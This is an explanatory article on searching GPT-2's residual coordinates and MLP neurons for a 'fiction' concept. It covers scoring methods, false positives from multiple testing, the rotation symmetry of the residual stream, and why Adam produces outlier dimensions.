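# Searching GPT-2's residual stream for concepts, neuron by neuron: what it can and cannot find

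## What would it mean for a GPT-2 neuron to stand for fiction?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. OpenAI announced it in 2019. Inside the model, text exists only as lists of numbers, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out how those numbers relate to the text. The simplest method is to study the numbers one at a time. A researcher picks one internal unit, runs many texts through the model, sorts them by the highest value the unit reached, and reads the ones at the top. If those are all short stories, the researcher might call the unit a fiction neuron.

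The question is ambiguous because researchers use "neuron" for two quite different parts of GPT-2, and "fiction", as a label for text, can mean at least three things. Separating these meanings requires a short description of the model.

### From a sentence to a prediction

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced the model, gives it a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser. Its example phrase, "Data visualization empowers", splits into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".

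For each token, GPT-2 looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, the list has 768 numbers. The model then adds a vector from a second table for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector GPT-2 keeps for each token through the rest of its computation. Each of the 768 numbers in that vector is a residual coordinate.

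The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose vector might at first contain information about both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), processes each token's vector separately. It computes 3,072 hidden values from the 768 coordinates, applies a nonlinear function to each, and converts the results back into 768 numbers.

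What matters most for a neuron-by-neuron search is how a layer delivers its result. OpenAI's code, which DagsHub hosts in a copy, does it in two short lines, x = x + a and x = x + m, where x is the token's vector, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, so that after 12 layers the residual stream holds a sum:

x(final) = token vector + position vector + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

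The model rescales this final vector and takes its dot product with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This gives 50,257 scores, which the model then converts into probabilities. The prediction for what follows "Data visualization empowers" comes from the vector at the last token, "powers". To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats the procedure.

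Nobody labelled the stories in GPT-2's training data. According to *Better language models*, OpenAI trained the model simply to predict the next word. So if some unit tracks fiction, the most likely reason is that the information improves those predictions. For example, different words follow a closing quotation mark in a novel than in a court report.

### Four sizes and one training set

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes. The layer counts and widths below come from Radford and colleagues. The counts of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come from documentation on Mintlify. The MLP columns follow from the layer counts and widths, since the hidden part of each MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream.

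| Model | Parameters | Layers | Residual coordinates | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

Some older work refers to GPT-2 small and medium as "117M" and "345M". Those parameter counts were wrong, and OpenAI later corrected them in the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository.

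All four GPT-2 models were trained on WebText. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had already judged worth reading, so they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, a measure of other users' approval. After removing duplicates and cleaning the data, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, with no links from after December 2017. They removed all Wikipedia pages because other datasets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made their test results harder to interpret. A researcher who uses Wikipedia articles as the non-fiction half of a comparison is therefore using a source that OpenAI deliberately excluded.

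It is hard to say how much fiction GPT-2 saw in training. It saw some, since Radford and colleagues found *The Jungle Book* in both WebText and a test set of children's books. But according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, OpenAI never released WebText, so outsiders cannot count the stories in it. Much of the later work uses OpenWebText, a public imitation.

### Coordinates, MLP neurons and directions

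In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use "neuron" for any single dimension of the output of any component. Their example is BERT base, another language model, where the output of one layer has 768 neurons. By that usage, every residual coordinate in GPT-2 is a neuron. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* announced explanations for "all 307,200 neurons" in GPT-2, which is the number of MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and includes no residual coordinates. Two researchers could therefore each claim to have examined every neuron in GPT-2 XL without having examined any of the same units.

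The two sorts of unit also behave differently. An MLP neuron is one of the hidden values inside a layer's MLP, and its activation, the value it takes on a given token, is

h = GELU(w · x + b)

Here x is the token's residual stream vector after rescaling, w is this neuron's own list of weights, b is a constant, and GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. An MLP neuron can therefore be almost "off". When it is on, it adds its own fixed pattern, scaled by h, to the residual stream.

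A residual coordinate is one slot in a running total, with no weights or nonlinearity of its own. In GPT-2 small, 12 attention and 12 MLP sublayers add to it one after another. Its value can be positive or negative, and no value naturally means "off". The same coordinate exists at every depth, so a claim about "coordinate 300" means little unless it names the layer. A coordinate also need not mean anything by itself, since a model may store concepts as overlapping combinations of coordinates (superposition), and a few coordinates hold unusually large values on most tokens or on certain ones (outlier dimensions).

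A combination of slots is called a direction: a list of weights, one per coordinate. A text's score on the direction is the dot product of its activation vector with those weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream had only three coordinates, and that two stories and two news reports gave these vectors:

- story A: (3, 2, 1)
- story B: (1, 0, 4)
- news report C: (2, 3, 1)
- news report D: (0, 1, 4)

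No single coordinate separates the stories from the news reports. Sorting by the first gives A, C, B, D, with stories and news alternating. The second also mixes them, and the third has the same two values in both groups. But the difference between the first two coordinates, which is the direction with weights (1, −1, 0), does separate them. Story A scores 3×1 + 2×(−1) + 1×0 = 1, story B also scores 1, and both news reports score −1. Someone who checked the coordinates only one by one would wrongly conclude that the model has no information about fiction.

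A single residual coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. An MLP neuron also starts from a direction, the weights w, then adds its constant and applies GELU. In practice, researchers find the weights by training rather than guessing them by hand. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as fiction or non-fiction, from a model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights are a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to learn a long list of directions and rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. Each learned direction, with its activation on each token, is an SAE feature.

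### Three senses of "fiction"

A concept here is a property of text that a person can name and label. "Fiction" can refer to at least three such properties. A text can contain the word "fiction" (a mention), be about fiction (the topic), or be a work of fiction (the genre). The same distinctions apply to history and romance.

| | Mention: the word appears | Topic: the text is about it | Genre: the text is an instance of it |
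|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "The prosecutor called the alibi a fiction." | "Her second novel sold well, though reviewers disliked the ending." | "Marta pushed open the cellar door and found the lamp still burning." |
| History | "The browser deletes its history when you close it." | "The department hired two medievalists last year." | "In May 1453 the Ottoman army took Constantinople." |
| Romance | "Romanian is a Romance language." | "The publisher wants every love story on its list to end happily." | "He took her hand on the platform, and she let the train leave without her." |

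The sentence about the alibi contains the word "fiction" but has nothing to do with literature. The sentence about Marta is part of a story, but no single word in it identifies the genre, and it could conceivably come from a memoir. History is harder to classify than the table suggests, because a passage that narrates the past is both about history and a piece of historical writing. Romance is also complicated, because a wedding announcement is about love but is neither a love story nor a text about love stories.

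These distinctions are easy to lose in the neuron literature, partly because of how it defines its terms. Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed" or names of cities. That definition suits mentions very well but genre badly, since fiction is a property of the whole passage and most of its individual words could appear in any kind of text.

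A unit can track one of the three and ignore the others. A possible example is listed on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal units of language models. The unit is an SAE feature, so it is a direction and not a neuron in either sense. It is one of 24,576 directions that the researcher Joseph Bloom's autoencoder learned from the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the entrance to layer 5 (counting from 0). GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "references to fiction", which would cover both the mention and the topic. GPT-4o mini gave it a narrower label, mentions of the term "fiction" in various contexts.

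According to the entry, the feature's direction most raises the scores of the next tokens "fiction", "anthology", "novels" and "novelist", which are words people use when writing about books. The feature is active on only 0.022% of tokens, about one in 4,500. A unit that stayed active throughout every story would probably be active more often, although that depends on how much fiction the sample contains. If the narrower label is right, the feature should respond to the prosecutor's sentence and stay at zero for Marta in the cellar. A researcher who searched the catalogue for "fiction" and stopped at this entry would have found a unit for the word, or perhaps for talk about books, but no evidence that it detects stories.

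Another of Bloom's features on Neuronpedia, from the entrance to layer 9, concerns fiction in yet another sense, as the opposite of truth. Its labels describe the relationship between fact and fiction, it raises the scores of "folklore", "mythology" and "reality", and it is active on about one token in 210. OpenAI's warning, quoted on the Hugging Face card, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" is about whether the text GPT-2 produces is true. It does not rule out a unit inside the model that responds to discussions of fact and fiction, or one that responds to stories.

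The claim that a unit stands for fiction must be made more specific before anyone can test it. If "fiction" means the genre, the claim would be that the unit's value is generally higher on stories than on other writing, for many kinds of story, including those that never mention books. A stronger version would add that GPT-2 uses the unit, so that changing its value changes what the model predicts next.

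### Why researchers still use GPT-2

GPT-2 is tiny and dated by the standards of 2026, but it is convenient to study. Anyone can download it, and its Hugging Face card showed about 10.1 million downloads of the small version in one month this year. Cho and colleagues chose it for their teaching tool because it is well known, runs fast and resembles later models in its architecture. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six separate sparse autoencoder releases, from December 2023 to July 2024, and OpenAI has also published explanations for the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which studies how well researchers' methods recover the mechanisms inside a model, still runs three of its tasks on GPT-2 small.

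Researchers disagree about whether findings about GPT-2 carry over to other models. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to a laboratory mouse and claims that well-tested experiments on it transfer easily to most large language models because the basic architecture is the same. That conclusion seems hasty. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another, and that a mechanism might carry over in some respects, such as its function, but not in others, such as its position in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), which traced how the model processes sentiment, leaves open whether the two-stage pattern it found is general or specific to GPT-2's scale and training.

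*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also provides some direct evidence that architecture matters. It compared circuits, the groups of components that carry out a given task, across six models, and found that the type of attention predicted the circuits' shape more reliably than the number of parameters did. In models with grouped-query attention, a newer and more efficient design, the circuits were concentrated in one or two attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). In models of similar size with the older multi-head design, which GPT-2 uses, they were diffuse. This weakens the assumption that a shared basic architecture is enough for a fiction unit to carry over between models, but it does not show that one would fail to, because the study compared attention heads and not residual coordinates or MLP neurons.

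## How is a neuron-by-neuron search carried out?

A researcher can pick a unit and read the texts that activate it most, or pick a concept, such as fiction, and check which units' activations differ most between stories and other writing. Both approaches need a large table of activations with one row per token and one column per unit.

### Starting from a unit

For a residual coordinate in GPT-2 small, the steps are roughly these:

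1. Choose a coordinate and a layer.
2. Run a large collection of texts through the model and store the coordinate's value on every token.
3. Give each text a single number, usually the highest value on any of its tokens.
4. Sort the texts and read the top 20 or so, with the peak token marked.
5. Read the 20 texts with the lowest values too.
6. Name the pattern, then check the name against texts that played no part in choosing it.

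*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated most of this procedure for MLP neurons in a six-layer model whose activation function makes neurons easier to interpret than GPT-2's. For each neuron, the program took 20 top-activating examples of 1,024 tokens each from Neuroscope, a public catalogue. In each example, it found the token where the neuron activated most and removed all the other text. It then restored the preceding tokens one at a time, starting with the nearest, until the activation was at least half its full-text value. Next, it swapped the important tokens for plausible substitutes and kept the versions that still activated the neuron strongly.

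Trimming is very useful when searching for a genre. If a coordinate reaches its peak with only one word of context, it probably isn't detecting fiction, even if all 20 top texts come from novels. But residual coordinates have no natural "off" value, so the researcher would have to subtract each coordinate's average before applying the "half of the original value" rule. Otherwise, if a coordinate usually sits at 40 and peaks at 50, nearly every token passes.

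Foote and colleagues built each description from ten of a neuron's 20 examples, then tested it by using it to predict where the neuron would be active in the other ten. This is a valid but easy test, since all 20 examples came from the top of the ranking.

Reading texts by hand for every coordinate is impractical. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates at each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in total, so reading 40 texts for each would mean 368,640 readings.

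### Starting from labelled texts

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use labeled texts to narrow the search. They collect texts with and without the concept, set some aside for testing, and run the rest through the model, recording one number per coordinate per layer for each text. They then use a formula to score every coordinate by how well it separates the two groups, and test the highest-scoring coordinates on the texts set aside.

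In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched only the MLP neurons of Pythia, a family of open language models, for over 100 properties of text. They trained probes that could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a search for the single best neuron. To save time, they first discarded neurons with a small difference in means.

The mistakes of a one-unit probe can help us name the unit. Precision is the share of texts labeled fiction that are fiction, and recall is the share of all fiction texts that the probe labels correctly. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, high recall with low precision may mean that the unit tracks something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. For example, a unit that activates strongly on novels, memoirs and match reports may track narrative in general. High precision with low recall suggests that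 the unit tracks something narrower, such as dialogue.

Labels also limit the search to concepts that someone thought to label. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed a supervised ranking of neurons and an unsupervised one, which ranks them by correlating their activations across several networks. The unsupervised ranking can show which neurons deserve attention, but someone still has to read texts to find out what those neurons do.

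### Choices that change the result

The choice of layer affects which concepts a search is likely to find. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found more neurons specialised in words in the lower layers and more specialised in syntax in the higher ones. A search for fiction at layer 1 may therefore mostly find words common in stories. Searching all 12 layers avoids having to guess which layer to use, but if a coordinate scores highest at layers 6, 7 and 8, those results aren't independent, because each layer only adds to the running total and neighbouring layers often hold similar values.

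Next, the researcher has to turn hundreds of token values into one number per text. The last token is a natural choice in GPT-2 because only its vector can draw on the whole text. But its value also depends on which token it is, so a story that ends in a full stop may differ from one that ends mid-sentence for reasons unrelated to genre. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but loses detail. Gurnee and colleagues note that averaging cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Similarly, it can't distinguish a coordinate that is high throughout a story from one that is high only on quotation marks. Taking the maximum favors longer texts, which have more chances to reach a high value.

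Extreme values can also distort a coordinate's average. If 99 tokens have the value 0 and one has the value 3,000, the average is 30, which describes none of them. This makes outlier dimensions difficult to search.

Normalisation puts coordinates on a common scale, for example by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without it, coordinates with large values tend to dominate any ranking by raw difference. The researcher must also decide whether to read each vector before or after GPT-2 rescales it, because rescaling a vector with one huge coordinate shrinks the other 767.

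An MLP neuron's activation in GPT-2 never goes below about −0.17, but a residual coordinate can be strongly negative, and one that drops sharply on fiction is as informative as one that rises. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use the absolute difference in means, which treats drops and rises alike. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, present the same method without the absolute value. Sorting those scores from high to low would put the sharply dropping coordinate last.

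### Five ways to score a unit

Suppose each text has one value for a given coordinate. Let m₁ and s₁ be the average and standard deviation of these values over the fiction texts, and let m₀ and s₀ be the same for the non-fiction texts. The typical spread within a group is s = √((s₁² + s₀²)/2).

The table shows five common scores for two invented coordinates, assuming that values follow a bell curve and the groups are of equal size. Coordinate A averages 52 on fiction and 50 on non-fiction, with a spread of 10. Coordinate B averages 0.9 on fiction and 0.5 on non-fiction, with a spread of 0.4.

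| Score | How to compute it | If the unit is unrelated | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | m₁ − m₀ | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Cohen's d | (m₁ − m₀) / s | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correlation, r | Pearson correlation between the value and a label of 1 or 0; with equal groups, d / √(d² + 4) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | the share of all fiction/non-fiction pairs in which the fiction text has the higher value, with ties counting half | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
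| One-unit probe | the accuracy, on new texts, of a classifier that sees only this unit | 50% | 54% | 69% |

The raw difference ranks A first, but only because A's values are larger. Every other score ranks B first, and B is the better detector of fiction.

The scores that favour B are not fully independent of each other. With groups of equal size, r depends only on d, so the two always rank coordinates in the same order. AUC usually gives a similar order, but it uses only the ranking of the texts, so one story with an enormous value can barely change it. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the coordinate is reliably lower on fiction.

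A one-unit probe learns a cut-off from the training texts, often by logistic regression, and applies it to new ones. Gurnee and colleagues score their probes by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 suits rare concepts better than accuracy because, if only 1% of texts are fiction, a classifier that labels every text "not fiction" is 99% accurate.

All five scores can miss a coordinate that rises on some texts containing the concept and falls on others. For example, a coordinate might be +3 on half the stories, −3 on the other half and 0 on all other texts. Its difference in means, d and r would all be 0, and its AUC would be 0.5. Logistic regression would not detect the pattern either, although a probe that uses the best single cut-off would classify 75% of the texts correctly. The pattern would be obvious in a plot of the values.

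### What a search finds in pure noise

A hypothetical search compares 100 fiction texts with 100 non-fiction texts on all 9,216 coordinates, none of which is related to fiction. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations, not measurements from GPT-2, and they treat the coordinates as independent.

With 200 texts, chance alone gives each coordinate a correlation with the label that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√199, or about 0.07. A coordinate chosen in advance would exceed 0.14 in either direction only about one time in 20, the usual threshold of p < 0.05. But the researcher picks the best coordinate after testing them all. By chance, the best of 768 coordinates would reach about 0.23 and the best of 9,216 about 0.27, and about 460 of the 9,216 would pass p < 0.05.

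A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.56 and an AUC of about 0.65. If the correlation is positive and the values follow a bell curve, about 15 of the coordinate's 20 highest texts would be fiction. A researcher who read those 20 would probably think they had found a coordinate for fiction.

Real coordinates depend on one another, particularly across neighbouring layers. The expected number of false positives is still about 460, but the actual number can vary far more from one collection of texts to another. The best correlation would tend to be somewhat lower, because 9,216 overlapping tries are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

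The same thing happens in actual networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper ran a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. It averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each of 300 sentences from IMDb, then correlated them with whether the sentence was positive or negative. The units tested were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, rather than single coordinates. Although the model had learned nothing, a number of these components passed p < 0.05.

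### Correction, held-out texts and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 / 9,216 is about 0.000005, so a coordinate would need a correlation of about 0.32 to pass. Noise alone would rarely produce a correlation that high, but many real effects would also fall short. A coordinate with a true correlation of 0.2 would usually fail with 200 texts, and the researcher would need roughly 500 to give it an even chance of passing.

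The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is below 0.05 × k / 9,216, and accepts the first k coordinates. This is meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted list on average. Accepting 100 coordinates would require the hundredth p-value to be below about 0.0005, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. The correction is better suited to listing candidates than to claiming that a particular neuron represents fiction.

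Another way to guard against chance correlations is to hold out some of the texts. If the researcher picks the best coordinate using half of the 200 texts, the best of 9,216 noise coordinates would reach a correlation of about 0.38, higher than it would with all 200. On the other 100 texts, that coordinate's expected correlation is zero, and it would usually land between −0.2 and 0.2. The researcher is now testing only one coordinate, so the ordinary threshold applies again. The two halves have to come from separate sources, because a coordinate that picks up a character's name will pass if chapters of one novel appear in both.

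Shuffling the labels shows what the whole search produces by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns "fiction" and "non-fiction" among the 200 texts, reruns the search, records the best correlation, and repeats this many times. A real result should have a stronger correlation than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. The test doesn't require the coordinates to be independent, because shuffling leaves the activations unchanged. It also takes little compute, since the activations are already stored. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even 20 random repeats are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05.

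These checks cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other differences between the two collections, such as source or format. Those differences are real, so their effects also remain after correction, reappear in held-out texts from the same sources and disappear when the labels are shuffled.

A comparison with a randomised model tests whether the result depends on the model's training. In the random BERT, a simple probe trained on whole layers also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, on texts left out of the probe's training. This is probably because even random weights give different words different vectors, which is enough to separate "awful" from "wonderful". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats cases like this as harder than the uncorrected correlations, because the effect is real but isn't evidence of what the model learned. For a fiction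 search, the researcher would run the same texts through a GPT-2 with random weights and see how much the best score drops.

Another option is to rotate the residual stream, replacing its 768 coordinates with 768 random directions at right angles to each other, and search again. If the best random direction separates fiction as well as the best coordinate does, the residual stream contains the information, but that coordinate has no special role in representing it.

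### How far ranking methods agree

If two reasonable scoring methods pick different coordinates, it is hard to say that either has found "the" unit for a concept. Fan and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three models related to each other but not to GPT-2. Each has 768 coordinates in the output of every layer. The concepts were mostly grammatical, such as parts of speech. Because the correct coordinates aren't known, they judged each method by how much its top 10, 30 and 50 coordinates overlapped with those of the other methods. The overlap is the number of coordinates on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1.

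| Method | How it ranks coordinates | Average overlap with other methods (BERT, parts of speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | difference in means | 0.27 |
| LCA | weights of a linear probe, with a mix of the Lasso and Ridge penalties | 0.26 |
| Lasso | weights of a linear probe that pushes most weights to zero | 0.24 |
| Ridge | weights of a linear probe that keeps all weights small | 0.18 |
| IoU | match between the tokens where the coordinate is high and the tokens with the concept | 0.16 |
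| Gaussian | adds the most helpful coordinate one at a time, assuming bell-shaped values | 0.09 |
| Random | chance | 0.02 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that two lists of 30 share about 13 coordinates, compared with one or two expected by chance. So the methods find something in common, but they disagree about more than half of each list. In the paper, Probeless and LCA shared 66% of their top neurons in BERT's first layer, while Probeless and IoU, which both work directly from activation values, never shared more than 30%. The abstract's summary, that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, is too generous because it describes the best pairs.

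Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods are similar. LCA and Lasso are nearly the same method, so it isn't surprising that they vote together, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can skew the vote. The agreement between Probeless and LCA is more convincing because LCA trains a probe, while Probeless only subtracts averages.

Researchers have often judged a ranking by giving its top coordinates to a classifier and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Fan and colleagues show why this doesn't work well. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen coordinates from BERT still identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for the best ranking.

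Antverg and Belinkov identify two problems with this approach. The first is that it doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the classifier. They tested three rankings on M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own ranking. They also found that the Gaussian classifier was partly memorising which words had which labels, because it could still learn the labels when they were assigned to words at random. A one-unit probe has much less capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to use one here.

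The second problem is that a coordinate can contain information the model doesn't use. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates and looked at M-BERT's predictions. For Spanish gender at layer 2, they shifted 50 coordinates chosen by Probeless towards the average for the other gender. The model then got 49% of the words wrong, and in 37% of all cases it gave the right word in the wrong gender. Across most of their M-BERT tests, Probeless needed fewer coordinates than the two probe-based rankings and had a larger effect, although its classification accuracy had usually been lower. In XLM-R, the linear probe's ranking did about as well as Probeless.

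This supports using the raw difference in means, even though it did poorly with coordinates A and B. But both results may have the same cause. The raw difference favours coordinates with large values, and changing those may disturb the output whatever they represent. Antverg and Belinkov found that Probeless tends to select coordinates that the model also uses for other attributes. None of these comparisons were made for a fiction search in GPT-2, so it would be sensible to rank the coordinates by both the raw difference and Cohen's d, and to be suspicious of any that rank highly only on the raw difference.

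## Does GPT-2 have any reason to put a concept on a single coordinate?

Almost nothing in GPT-2's architecture favors putting a concept on a single coordinate. Training may weakly favor it, because the usual training algorithm gives each weight its own step size. But the best-documented effect of this is that a few coordinates take huge values, which doesn't mean they represent concepts.

### The rotation argument

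Apart from a normalisation step, no layer of GPT-2 treats residual coordinates separately. A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, so each number this produces is a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates. The layer then writes its result back through another matrix.

Suppose we use a rotation matrix R to replace every residual vector x with Rx, which preserves all lengths and angles. We also rotate everything that writes to the stream, including the token and position vectors, and replace each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Each layer then computes (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, as before. The final scores don't change either, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, shows that this holds exactly for models whose normalisation step treats all directions alike.

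In the invented example, only a combination of coordinates could separate the two stories from the two news reports. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is 0.71 for both stories and −0.71 for both news reports. A researcher searching neuron by neuron would find a perfect fiction neuron in the rotated model and none in the original, even though the two models make identical predictions.

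Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters and a simplified normalisation step. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it far less than training with a different random seed does.

MLP neurons are different because GELU acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have values 2 and −2, GELU turns them into about 1.95 and −0.05. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply GELU and rotate back, we get about 2.00 and −2.00 instead, so the next matrix receives different input. We can therefore renumber MLP neurons freely, but we can't rotate them. Researchers call axes like these a privileged basis, meaning that something about the model makes them different from other directions. This is a reason to look for meaning in single MLP neurons,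 although it doesn't guarantee that each has only one meaning.

### What breaks the symmetry

GPT-2's normalisation step, LayerNorm, does depend on the axes. It subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. LayerNorm was therefore an obvious possible cause when researchers noticed that some residual coordinates in trained models were much larger than others.

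Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If a model stores its concepts in random directions, a token's residual values should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis in their model was far higher. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates went above 6 or below −6 somewhere in the test texts. When the researchers randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values were tied to the axes.

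They then trained a model with a normalisation step that doesn't depend on the axes, and the outliers remained. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for models of GPT-2's design, so LayerNorm isn't the cause.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the algorithm used to train most transformers. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step however we rotate the axes. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes its path depend on the axes, even when the quality of the model doesn't. For a gradient of (3, 4), gradient descent steps in the direction (3, 4), but Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along the first axis,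 which is the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out the alternatives they could think of, and later experiments tested its role directly. Kaul and colleagues found a kurtosis of 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with Adam and about 3 in one trained with gradient descent. But the second model was worse at predicting text, so it might have learned too little to develop outliers. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, addressed this by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each method until the losses matched. Gradient descent with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

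Kaul and colleagues also built a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates. Combined with a change to attention, it removed the outliers without making the model worse, which suggests that good predictions don't depend on them. But *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that ordinary Adam trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model less well in a rotated parameter space, and that broader rotations did more harm. So the usual axes may help Adam, though nobody has fully explained how.

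In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) studied the same dependence inside attention heads by training copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had rotated attention weights. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where each head attends differed by 56% in relative size. This is good evidence that the axes Adam uses affect what a model learns, but it is not direct evidence about concepts in the residual stream.

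This explains why some coordinates are unusual, but not why one would stand for fiction. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are a meaningless by-product of training, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that researchers have described the privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without identifying what it does. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, found coordinates that stand out in the attention weights of several layers. In OPT-125M, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates like GPT-2, they found 24. These coordinates could be channels shared between layers, but that is still a guess.

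Retraining a model can also move its concepts. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports training nine models of GPT-2 small's size from different random seeds, five successfully. When Oskin compared two models, their concepts lay in sets of directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated sets would be. This doesn't rule out single-coordinate concepts, since renumbering the coordinates could produce the same result. But in another experiment, he chose random axes before training and added a penalty that pushed the layers towards them. The models adopted those axes and performed just as well. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes more generally that transformers with the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Its evidence comes from models no larger than Pythia-70M.

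### More concepts than coordinates

Even if GPT-2 tended to align concepts with single coordinates, it probably wouldn't have enough coordinates for all of them. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so at most 768 directions in it can be at right angles to each other. But the model has a separate vector for each of 50,257 tokens, and it may also represent many more abstract concepts. One sparse autoencoder for layer 8 has 32,768 features, or about 43 per coordinate. The researcher chooses the number of features, so it isn't a count of the concepts in GPT-2, but the true number could easily be far above 768.

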